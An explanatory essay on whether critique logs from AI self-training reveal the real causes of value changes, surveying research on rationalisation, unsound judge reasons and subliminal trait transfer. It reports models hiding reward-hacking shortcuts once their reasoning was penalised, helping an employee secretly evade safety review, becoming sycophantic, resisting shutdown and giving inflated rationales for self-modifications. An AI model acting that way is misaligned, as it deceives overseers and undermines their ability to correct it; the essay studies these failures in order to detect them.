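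Still, a verdict can be predictable before the model has reached it, just as a friend's choice of film can often be predicted from his tastes before he has looked at the listings. The 9-billion-weight model got 65 per cent of the logic questions right without reasoning and 90 per cent with it, yet a probe could predict its reasoned answers with an AUC of 0.88. The activations must have contained information about where the reasoning would lead that the model couldn't yet use to answer directly.

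Cox and colleagues therefore also tested whether the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. At most 20 per cent of the answers flipped in 18 of the 20 combinations. Both exceptions were on the sports questions, with 52 per cent flipping in one of them. More answers flipped when they altered the reasoning to point to the wrong answer. On the anachronism questions, where reasoning improved accuracy least overall, more than half the answers flipped in every model.

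A model can reach a verdict without needing its own reasoning and still change that verdict when given someone else's reasoning. This is outcome B in the four-arm design for testing critiques. An early verdict therefore suggests that the critique was written to justify a decision already made, but it doesn't show that the critique will have no effect on the revision.

### Pushing the verdict the other way

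To find out whether the direction $w$ affects the answer or merely accompanies it, Cox and colleagues used activation steering. At every token that the model wrote, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the answer towards yes and a negative one towards no. In the two-number example, $\alpha = -1$ moves the first question from $(1.5, 1)$ to $(-0.5, 1)$, where the second question was. As a control, the researchers made shifts of the same size in random directions at right angles to $w$, since any large enough disturbance will make a model answer badly.

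Steering along $w$ often flipped correct answers, and did so more often than the random pushes in every combination of model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which the random pushes affected less. In one case, a model had correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After a push towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. With other flipped answers, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

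This experiment comes about as close as any to producing post-hoc rationalisation on demand. The experimenters changed the verdict, and the model gave reasons for the new one. A reader who saw only the text about Messi would think that a false belief about his career had caused the mistake, but the belief appeared because of the intervention.

However, the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from making the word "yes" more likely there. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and leave separating the two effects to future work. Strong steering also produced a lot of nonsense, with false premises and conclusions that didn't follow from them. They tested only one model that had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and steering rarely changed its answer, although probes could sometimes predict it. A critic that reasons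 for several pages before judging may be less committed at the start than these small models were. But newer models can solve more problems without writing anything down, as Lindsey reports of Claude Mythos 5.2, so they may also be able to reach harder verdicts early.

### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

An early verdict matters most if something other than the stated reason produced it. To create such cases, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. The hint was an expert's opinion, a label in the prompt's formatting, or an answer placed in the conversation as if the model had already given it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the written reasoning didn't mention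 the hint.

Before the model began reasoning, nonlinear probes could predict whether it was about to switch, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. The researchers also compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the complete reasoning and judged whether the hint had caused the answer. The probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano when they used the model's internal state from before the reasoning, and better when they used its state from after the reasoning.

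An AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 is far from perfect prediction, and the probe may have detected something other than a decision. A model is presumably more likely to follow a hint on questions it can't answer, so activations that reflect this inability would also predict a switch. In one model, on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, a probe could identify the answer the expert had favoured with 99 per cent accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell in the middle to roughly 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, and rose to 95 per cent near the end. The hint seems to have become relevant again as the model approached its answer, though it never appeared in the text.

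Of the three hints, the answer attributed to the model itself was the most effective. This is a concern for anyone running a critique loop, where prompts can have a similar form. The stock instruction in the 2022 pipeline is worded as if the answer is harmful, so the critic only has to explain a verdict it has already been given. The critic can still disagree, as it did when it called the revised grocery answer "perfect", but a developer who wants the verdict to depend on the reasons should at least ask whether the answer breaks the principle before asking how.

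### Explanations as predictions

Outside such experiments, researchers haven't planted the cause, so they don't know in advance what to look for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, dealt with this by treating every explanation as a prediction. If a model gave an answer because of some feature of the prompt, changing that feature should change the answer. They built a system that searches real conversations for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and compares how often the behaviour occurs before and after each edit.

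In one case, a model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. Popularity is a plausible reason for choosing a show, but it doesn't explain this drop, because the show was just as popular after the move.

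In another case, closer to values, a model helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight because a line in its system prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Without that line, the model always declined. An overseer who saw "honest" among the principles in a log would be unlikely to expect it to have that effect.

The researchers also asked models to explain their own behaviour, then had other models use these explanations to predict the effects of edits. The predictors did just as well from the conversation alone, whether the model explaining itself had 8 billion weights or 397 billion. Karvonen and colleagues then used the results of earlier edits to train models to explain themselves. The new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, so they misled strong predictors, though they helped weak ones.

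They also found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behavior. They trained two models to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. In both cases, the model predicting effects on itself did no better than the other model. Nisbett and Wilson would have expected this, since they argued that people explain themselves with the same theories an observer would use.

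The system's findings are subject to a selection effect, because it looks for unexpected behaviour, and behaviour is often unexpected when its cause isn't the obvious one. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier work on classifying data in tables had found models' explanations helpful, and critiques of plainly harmful answers may be more like those cases. A developer can check this by taking a sample of privacy critiques, editing each original answer so that it no longer invades anyone's privacy, leaving everything else in place, and counting how often the critic still rejects it. At one or two dollars per investigation, checking 500 entries would cost $500 to $1,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model.

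### Judges that are right for the wrong reason

In loops that train on preference labels, the critic is a judge that compares two answers. Many developers now use generative reward models, which write out reasons before they choose. They usually train such a judge by rewarding it for a correct choice, regardless of the reasons it gives.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested whether judge models that make good choices also give good reasons for them. They split human experts' written reasons for each comparison into separate points and had each judge list five reasons of its own. Another model matched the two lists, pairing each of the judge's reasons with at most one human reason. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

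One comparison concerned advertisements for a game called Tips, limited to 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B, mainly because answer A never named the game and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 model also chose B and found three of the experts' four reasons, scoring 75 per cent. The smaller o3-mini chose B too, but its reasons were that B had a heading describing the ads as under 100 characters, used emoji and labelled its options clearly, and it scored zero. Both judges would have produced the same preference label for this pair. Across the whole test they were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. The best of the 19 models reached only about 40 per cent on that measure.

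Training the judge only on correct choices made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25 to 21 per cent, and from 24 to 17 per cent on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. Wang and colleagues think the judge often picked the winner first and then praised it. The judge wrote its reasons before its choice, so the order of the text would not have revealed this. Alternatively, the judge may still have compared the answers silently but stopped writing the comparison down because nothing rewarded it.

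Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured the same problem by calculating the share of a judge's correct choices whose reasons miss the point. In their example, a judge prefers the kinder of two replies to someone who froze during a presentation, but does so because the reply uses bullet points. On one benchmark, a 14-billion-weight judge had unsound reasons for 40.0 per cent of its correct choices. After training on correct choices alone, this share rose to 46.9 per cent, even though accuracy improved from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent. With an 8-billion-weight judge, the share rose on two of the three benchmarks and fell slightly on the third.

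Lai and colleagues found that the soundness of a judge's reasons matters a great deal in training, even though the update formula for preference labels contains only the choice. They used two judges with nearly equal accuracy, about 74 and 75 per cent on that benchmark, to train copies of the same model. One judge had unsound reasons for 40 per cent of its correct choices and the other for 59 per cent. The model trained with the first judge kept improving, while the one trained with the second got much worse, although its rewards kept rising. Across the judges they compared, the quality of the trained model had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's accuracy, but 0.92 to 0.96 with a stricter score that required both a correct choice and a sound reason. They compared only a few judges, several of them variants of one another, so these correlations are less precise than they look.

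Lai and colleagues think that the model in training learns to exploit whatever features actually affect the judge's choices. A benchmark tests a judge on a fixed set of answers, in which the kind answers may also be the ones with bullet points. During reinforcement learning, however, the model keeps writing new answers. If the judge favors bullet points, the model will learn to write more of them, and eventually a cold answer with a list will beat a kind answer without one. The judge's reasons were useful because they helped predict its future choices, which is also what an overseer wants from a critique log.

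Both studies use a doubtful standard for a good reason. Wang and colleagues compared the judges' reasons with those people had given for their own preferences, the kind of report that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. For two of their three benchmarks, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the reference reasons after telling it which answer was better, so those reasons are post-hoc. They may still be the right reasons for preferring an answer, but matching them can't show that a judge's reasons produced its choice.

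### When training scores the reasons

One remedy is to reward good reasons as well. Wang and colleagues multiplied a score for the reasons by a score for the choice, so that a judge had to do well on both. Rationale consistency rose to 37 per cent, and one-sided praise fell to 0.05 per cent of reasons. On other benchmarks, the judges were also about 4 to 6 points more accurate than judges trained on choices alone, which suggests that better reasons helped them choose. R-Align used a similar reward and reduced the 14-billion-weight judge's unsound share to 29.2 per cent.

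But when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge's choices stopped agreeing with the reasons it had just given. Training had taught it to write what the experts would write, but had not made its choices depend on what it wrote. A developer who trained a critic to write admirable critiques could get the same result, even as the critiques in the log improved.

A training run at Google accidentally discouraged bad reasons instead. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning by mistake. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security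 Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

The model discussed shortcuts less openly, with hacking-related terms appearing 61 per cent less often in its reasoning. But features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

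If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An auditor who tracked the language of the reasoning would have reported a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

The same could happen to critiques. Suppose a critic sometimes rejects answers for being too short, though no principle forbids short answers. If the developer penalises every critique that mentions length, the critic may stop preferring long answers, or it may keep preferring them and write about helpfulness instead. Google cites the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

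Rewards for good reasons are less risky, since they add something to the text without teaching the model to hide anything, but they still make the log less useful for detecting rationalisation. One-sided praise was a warning sign in Wang and colleagues' judges because nobody had trained them to avoid it. Once training has removed almost all of it, its absence is weak evidence that the judge no longer picks a winner first. Developers who train critics on the quality of their critiques should therefore keep some tests out of training, preferably ones that measure how choices respond to edits.

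### An early verdict can still come from the principle

A verdict that probes detect before the critique is written could still come from the principle, because the model reads the principle first. A pharmacist who sees two drugs on one prescription may know immediately that they are dangerous together, and only then explain why. It would be odd to call her explanation a rationalisation, because her knowledge of the interaction produced both the verdict and the explanation. The first link excludes verdicts reached on grounds other than the principle, so it doesn't exclude an early verdict that came from the principle.

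Cox and colleagues provide some support for this. When they translated their probe directions into words, they more often found general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism questions, than labels for the answers. The models seem to have recognised something relevant about the question, which then determined the answer. In the wifi case, a probe might similarly detect that the model has recognised an intrusion. If the instruction had led the model to look for intrusions, the principle would have had its effect before the critique began.

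However, their prompts contained no principles that the experimenters could vary, so the results can't show where the early verdicts came from. The verdicts could equally have come from habits learned in earlier training. Such habits can override a principle in the prompt even when the model's explanation still uses the principle's words. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that models trained to act against a principle increasingly reinterpreted it to justify what they had learned to do.

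A developer could test whether an early verdict comes from the principle in the prompt by changing the principle and probing for the verdict before the critique starts. Suppose a father wants to read his daughter's messages, and the answer under review helps him do it. The critic is given either the privacy principle or the child-safety principle. If a probe predicts that the critic will reject 80 per cent of such answers under the privacy principle and 30 per cent under the child-safety principle, the principle has already affected the verdict, and the early verdict is no cause for alarm. If the figures are 80 and 78 per cent, the verdict came from somewhere else, even if every critique cites the principle in its prompt.

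The developer would have to train the probe on other cases, where each principle sometimes leads to each verdict, or the probe might only detect which principle is in the prompt. In a cruder version without a probe, the developer asks for a one-word verdict with no critique and compares how often each verdict appears under the two principles. Nobody seems to have published either experiment on the critics in a self-training loop.

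Even a favourable result wouldn't show that the critique gives the real reason for the verdict. The stock instruction, which doesn't list privacy, might well have led the model to reject the wifi answer because hacking is illegal, and the model might then have added privacy because it sounded right. In that case, the instruction would have produced the verdict, but the logged reason would be wrong. To check the reason, the developer has to edit the case itself, for example by making the neighbour's network open to everyone, and see whether the verdict changes.

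### Signs of rationalisation

Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation, so a developer needs the test as well as the sign.

| Sign | Test | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the verdict before the critique begins | Change the principle and see whether the early verdict changes | The principle took effect while the model was reading |
| The verdict stays the same without the critique | Supply a sensible critique based on another principle | The model reasons silently |
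| The verdict stays the same when an edit removes the fault that the critique cites | Remove the other possible faults, one at a time and together | The answer had several faults, each sufficient for rejection |
| The critique praises one answer and ignores the other | Swap the order of the answers, then edit the praised feature | The judge compared them but didn't write it down |
| The verdict doesn't follow from the stated reasons | Show another model only the reasons and ask which verdict they support | The critique skips an obvious step |
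| Bad reasons disappear from the log during training | Measure the behaviour without using the log, and compare a run that didn't score the reasons | The model has stopped acting on those reasons |

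## Value changes that no record mentions

Even if every critique in a log passes these tests, so that each one follows from its principle and shapes the revision, and the trained model protects privacy in line with the critiques, the same training may also have made the model more flattering. The log would contain no critique about flattery. The reason-traceability criterion excludes such cases by requiring a complete log. The over-trained models of 2022 failed this requirement because they gave stock reassurance, which anyone could see in their answers. Researchers have since found traits that pass from one model to another through training data that seems to contain no trace of them.

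### A fondness for owls, learned from numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered the best-known example in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt such as "You love owls." They ask it to continue short lists of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the system prompt, yet it often names the owl as its favourite animal and brings owls into its answers to everyday requests, such as telling a short story.

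A critique log for this training could be entirely accurate without any entry relating to owls. For example, a critic could compare each list with a principle about following the user's format and correctly note that the list has at most ten numbers, each with at most three digits.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training settings. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. When training could adjust all the weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time. With the most restrictive version of a low-rank adapter, a common technique that confines each update to a few directions, the figure rose to 87 per cent. They reported each method at the learning rate that transferred the preference most strongly, so 87 per cent is closer to a worst case than a typical one. Both students learned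 from the same lists, so a log of the data would have been identical for each, even though one changed far more than the other.

The effect has limits. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), only one of four models picked up a meaningful preference from a prompted teacher, and a more complex bias, the opinion that AI is superior to humans, did not transfer. Having a favourite animal is also very different from holding a value.

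### Why a shared origin matters

According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and the student derive from the same model. They normally do in self-training, where the model being trained, or a close copy, writes the data. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why this shared origin matters.

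Let the student have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. After a prompt $x$, each model gives every possible next token a score. Let $J(x)$ be the table that lists how fast each score changes as each weight changes. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\,\delta$. If training reduces the squared distance between the two sets of scores, one step changes the student's weights by

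$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, \delta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J(x)^{\top}$ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this step brings the student closer to the teacher, we multiply it by $\delta$, weight by weight, and add up the results:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta \, \lVert J(x)\,\delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

Because a squared length can't be negative, the step moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst neither towards nor away from it, whether the prompt is for numbers, a recipe or anything else. A similar product determines whether training on critiques improves a model's answers, but that product could be positive or negative.

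Suppose a model has only two weights, and raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 gives it a preference for owls, so $\delta = (1, -1)$. The score of some number rises by 0.3 per unit of the first weight and 0.1 per unit of the second, so the teacher's score for that number is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ higher than the student's. Training the student to close this gap moves its weights in proportion to $0.2 \times (0.3, 0.1) = (0.06, 0.02)$. The dot product of this change with $\delta$ is $0.06 - 0.02 = 0.04$, which is positive, so the student's preference for owls has increased slightly.

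Now suppose we train an unrelated model on the same number. Its preference for owls depends on its weights in the same way, but the number's score depends on them the other way round, by 0.1 and 0.3. This student's weights move in proportion to $(0.02, 0.06)$, so the product is $-0.04$ and its preference for owls falls slightly.

The calculation gives the direction of a single small step. It doesn't show how far many steps will move the student, and Feng and colleagues' 3 per cent suggests that they can move it very little. The calculation also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a system prompt doesn't change them. It therefore applies to a prompted teacher only if some small change in the weights would have had nearly the same effect as the prompt. A shared origin isn't necessary for transfer either, since Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base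 models.

The 2022 pipeline had roughly the structure that the theorem describes, with the helpful model as the teacher and the pretrained model as the student. If the researchers trained the helpful model from the pretrained one, as is usual, then $\delta$ was everything that RLHF changed, including a tendency to go along with bad requests. A revision about wifi passwords would teach the student to refuse, but might also push it slightly towards the helpful model's other tendencies. The push may have been tiny, and RLHF may change a model too much for the theorem to apply. But if there was a push, a critique of what an answer says would be unlikely to mention it.

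### Traits carried by the choice of examples

A judge that only picks the better of two answers can still give the model a trait, even though it writes none of the training text. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that selecting examples from an existing preference dataset can have this effect. One model learned to answer in Spanish from a subset that contained no Spanish. Other selections made models prefer a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. The effects also carried over between model families, so they don't depend on a shared origin.

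Their explanation is that most training examples pull a model very slightly towards or away from a given behaviour, even when they are unrelated to it in meaning. In an unselected dataset, many of these pulls cancel. Suppose 10,000 examples each pull by one unit, towards or away at random. The total will typically be about 100 units from zero. If 52 per cent pull one way and the rest pull the other, the expected total is 400. Someone reading the examples one at a time could not tell 52 per cent from 50. Lecture notes from MIT on the same theory describe the result as amplifying tendencies the model already had, rather than giving it new information.

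Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that preference labels alone can pass a judge's trait on to the model being trained.

A bias in a judge's choices can be hard to see in a critique log because it doesn't have to make any single choice unreasonable. When two answers both respect privacy, the judge can give a sound reason for preferring either. If something other than the stated reasons shifts many of these close decisions in the same direction, each entry will still seem reasonable.

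### How OLMo 3 learned to give in

These experiments were designed to produce hidden effects. The study of OLMo 3 by Blank and colleagues is more worrying because nobody intended the effect. Preference training made the model give in to wrong corrections 32 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although none of the training examples showed this behaviour.

Blank and colleagues measured the behaviour with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. After each correct answer, they challenged the model in 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to the claim that research proved it wrong. None of these challenges proposed another answer. Preference training made the model yield to them more readily. When the researchers named a specific wrong answer, the model already switched about 97 per cent of the time before the training, and it did so at about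 the same rate afterwards.

The researchers had a language model score every pair of answers without telling it which had been preferred, and it found agreement with the user in about 6 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was preferred just 10.6 per cent of the time. A critic who wrote an honest reason for each of those preferences would usually have praised the answer that corrected the user. The model trained on the whole dataset nevertheless became more likely to abandon a correct answer.

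The behaviour could be predicted from which pair of models had written the answers. Blank and colleagues had various models write new answers to the same prompts and trained 15 students, each on answers from a different pair. Each row of this table shows how often the two writers and the resulting student gave in. Before training, the student gave in 12 per cent of the time.

| Writer of preferred answers | Writer of rejected answers | Student after training |
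|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 5.3% | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, 6.7% | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | 28.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B, 46.4% | OLMo-2-32B, 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 24.2% | Llama-3.1-8B, 44.9% | 5.1% |

The student's compliance depends more on the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in than on the preferred writer's own rate. OLMo-2-7B gives in nearly half the time and Qwen3-4B rarely does, but OLMo-2-7B's answers produced a less compliant student. Qwen3-4B was preferred over a writer that almost never gives in.

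The mathematics of direct preference optimisation suggests why. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels for an answer $y$ is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected writer give to that answer. The student learns to favour whatever the first writer is more likely to say than the second. It can then carry this over to situations missing from the data, such as a user who insists that a right answer is wrong. Across the 15 students, the logarithm of the ratio between the writers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' own rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). Swapping the labels in the original pairs, which Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B had written, almost eliminated the behaviour. This was no cure, because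 the student also became much worse at general-knowledge questions, with its accuracy falling from 56 to 39 per cent. (About a fifth of its replies contained no readable choice.)

Blank and colleagues couldn't find a particular set of examples responsible for the effect. Their tracing method had earlier removed 63 per cent of a different unwanted behaviour by filtering out 30,000 examples, but for OLMo 3, filtering out as many as 60,000 barely helped. Training on 75,000 randomly chosen pairs by the two Qwen models reproduced nearly the full effect. A log with one entry per example has no natural place to record such a cause, because no particular example is responsible.

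The effect seems to extend beyond one training formula and one model. Six related methods that also contrast preferred and rejected answers made OLMo 3 at least as sycophantic. In Tülu 3, another open model, the original preference training had slightly reduced the rate of giving in, from 11 to 7 per cent. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that training with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27 per cent instead.

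### From two teachers to one self-critic

OLMo 3 did not learn from its own critiques. Two outside models wrote the answers in the half of the main dataset that caused most of the effect. In the other half, a GPT model judged answers from a pool of 23 models, which is closer to a self-training loop. Training on that half alone raised the rate only to 21 per cent. Blank and colleagues suggest that an extreme contrast between the writers is less likely when the answers come from many models. They tested only student models with 7 or 8 billion weights, on one kind of question.

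In a self-critique loop, the same model usually writes the first answer and the revision, so the contrast between them should be smaller still. But the model writes the revision after reading a critique of its first answer and a demand to change it, which may affect more than the content of the revision. If a developer uses these pairs to train a student to prefer the revision, the student may learn to concede more readily as well as to protect privacy.

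This is a conjecture, and apparently no one has published a test of it. A developer could test it cheaply by challenging the model's correct answers to factual questions before and after training. If the model gives in more often after training, the developer could train another copy on pairs whose revisions are just as good but were written without a critique. A smaller increase in that copy would suggest that the critiques contributed to the change, though not through anything they recommended.

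### Experts reading ordinary data

A log that omits a side effect might still be useful if experts could infer the side effect from the training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts can do this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They collected datasets that read like ordinary training material but changed a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples and chose one behaviour from a list of eight that they expected the data to cause. They were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, which was that high because many of the datasets caused several of the behaviours.

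A frontier model was right 86 per cent of the time, but it identified the behaviour that a dataset had been built to cause in 57 per cent of cases, against 21 per cent for the researchers and 12.5 per cent for guessing. When it missed that behaviour, its answer was usually that the trained model would resist being shut down, which was true of 67 per cent of the datasets in the test.

Ye and colleagues had searched for surprising datasets, so these were harder than average. But the readers knew that each dataset had a side effect and had a short list to choose from, advantages an auditor lacks. There is also at least one case from a commercial model. Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach business skills to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made it more dishonest, which was discovered after deployment. Critiques explaining why each answer in such a dataset was good business advice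 might all have been correct.

### Reasons with no change to match

A log can also contain reasons for improvements that didn't happen. Two studies from November 2026 found something like this in AI systems that revise themselves. Both systems changed the text a model reads but not its weights, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about training.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. In each of 54 runs, a model drafted a new prompt, tried it in conversations, and either adopted it with a written rationale or declared itself finished. GPT-4o almost never declared itself finished, and in one extended run it reached version 101. In its rationale for version 50, it called the change a "remarkable evolution" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. But the new prompt kept the same eight sections as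 the old one and mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Pioneering" for "Innovative". Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and described the result as "a genuine step forward".

Stroganov then checked a sample of the adopted changes. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one. The same model, running under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced each one. It judged each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

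| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o gave a confident rationale for every change, but the judge couldn't reliably tell the results apart in any of the 20 comparisons. Its test questions were mostly routine requests, so harder ones might have revealed a difference, and GPT-4o is also an old model. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, apparently because its long prompts led to wordier, less concrete answers. Most of the wins for the two Claude models came from their first version, which replaced an empty prompt. Each comparison used one answer per prompt.

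An overseer would have had no warning from the models' own records. Stroganov searched 631 rationales, evaluation notes and declarations from the runs in which models tried to improve themselves, and found none in which a model considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 5 that improved a program over 15 sessions and read a short statement of values at the start of each one. A statement about openness called for bold changes, and one about conservation called for caution. On a programming-contest problem, agents given the openness statement averaged about 572,000 points, and those given the conservation statement averaged about 512,000. The model's records changed along with its results, but not in the way an overseer might expect.

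When the agents could rewrite their statements between sessions, those averages moved to about 557,000 and 537,000, so the gap shrank from 60,000 points to 20,000. The statements still affected the score, but less than before. Meanwhile, they grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. An overseer who read only the statements would have seen more and more text about values, but not its shrinking effect on the score. Liang and colleagues didn't examine why the agents rewrote the statements, and a contest score is at best an indirect measure of values.

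A critic in a self-training loop could make GPT-4o's mistake and describe a revision as far more respectful of privacy when only the adjectives have changed. Fine-tuning on that revision would have almost the same effect as fine-tuning on the first answer. A thousand such critiques in the log would look like evidence of a large value change, so the number of critiques recommending a change is a poor measure of how much the model has changed.

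### How complete a log needs to be

A log can therefore be accurate in every entry and still omit the main cause of a value change. A doctor's notes may justify each prescription without revealing that she prescribes too many antibiotics, because the excess shows up only when someone counts the prescriptions. In the cases above, the causes included which models wrote the answers, a slight bias in how someone selected them, and whether training used a low-rank adapter. These are facts about a whole dataset or training run, so there is no reason for a critique of one answer to mention them.

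A developer could log such facts separately. OLMo 3's developers had documented which models wrote its preference data. Anyone who had also measured how often those models give in could have predicted that OLMo 3 would become more compliant. A log with this kind of record would contain the cause of the change but not a reason for it, because no principle supported abandoning correct answers. The change would fail the criterion, which seems to be the right result here.

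Every model would probably fail this criterion, though, if it were applied without exceptions. Training on almost any data shifts many behaviours a little, and most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues examined caused more than one of the eight behaviours they tested. People also fail the criterion. Someone who moves to a small town may become more patient with strangers without having had a reason to, and few would call that change illegitimate. A usable criterion therefore has to allow some unexplained change.

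One way to set a limit is to measure how much of the total change is unexplained. Let $d_k$ be the change in behaviour $k$, in percentage points, and let $u_k$ be the part that remains when the developer replaces the critiques with ones based on a different principle. The unexplained share is then

$$U = \frac{\sum_k |u_k|}{\sum_k |d_k|}$$

Here is an invented example:

| Behaviour | Change after training | Part that remains with other critiques |
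|---|---|---|
| Protects privacy | +20 | +4 |
| Gives in to wrong corrections | +20 | +20 |
| Makes jokes | −2 | −2 |

The unexplained share is $26/42$, or 62 per cent. If the developer had never tested whether the model gives in to wrong corrections, the share would have been $6/22$, or 27 per cent. A developer can therefore get a low figure by testing few behaviours. The formula also gives a loss of humour the same weight as a loss of honesty. A single limit such as 30 per cent would be easy to meet and would mean little.

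It would be better to set separate limits according to what is at stake. For the value that the critiques are supposed to teach, a developer who credits them should be able to show that more than half of the change depends on them. For behaviours such as dishonesty, giving in to pressure or resisting shutdown, any unexplained increase that the developer can reliably detect should count against the model, whatever its share of the total change. With five training runs on each side and the standard error of about 1.3 points from the four-arm design, increases above roughly 2.5 points would need an explanation. OLMo 3's 20-point increase would be far over that limit. Developers could choose their own limits for changes in how a model jokes.

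Even this limit would produce false alarms. A developer who tests 100 behaviours should expect a few to rise by more than 2.5 points by chance, and would have to repeat those tests with new training runs. Missed changes are harder to deal with. When Feng and colleagues asked student models for their favourite animal in one word, many answered "Qwen", the name of the model, yet mentioned the animal they had learned to favour in their everyday answers. A developer therefore needs to check ordinary conversations as well as ask directly, and needs some idea of what to look for. Methods that recover hidden traits as text could suggest behaviours that nobody had thought to test.

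## Tracing a value change to training examples

Suppose a model protects people's privacy more after self-training than before. A developer who has kept the training data can investigate which examples caused the change. Training-data attribution methods score each example for its contribution to a behaviour. Each critique in a log belongs to an example, so the developer can check whether the examples with privacy critiques are the ones that made the model more protective.

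### Leaving examples out

The reference test is to remove an example, train the model again from the same starting point, and compare the two models. If the model trained without the wifi revision is less protective of privacy, that revision contributed to the change. But testing each entry in a log of 10,000 would take 10,000 training runs. To avoid this kind of repeated training, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, looked for a way to estimate the result without retraining.

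Two runs on identical data can also produce different models, because a random seed sets things like the order of the examples. As Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK*, the data can't explain that difference. The developer has to average over several runs or keep the seed fixed.

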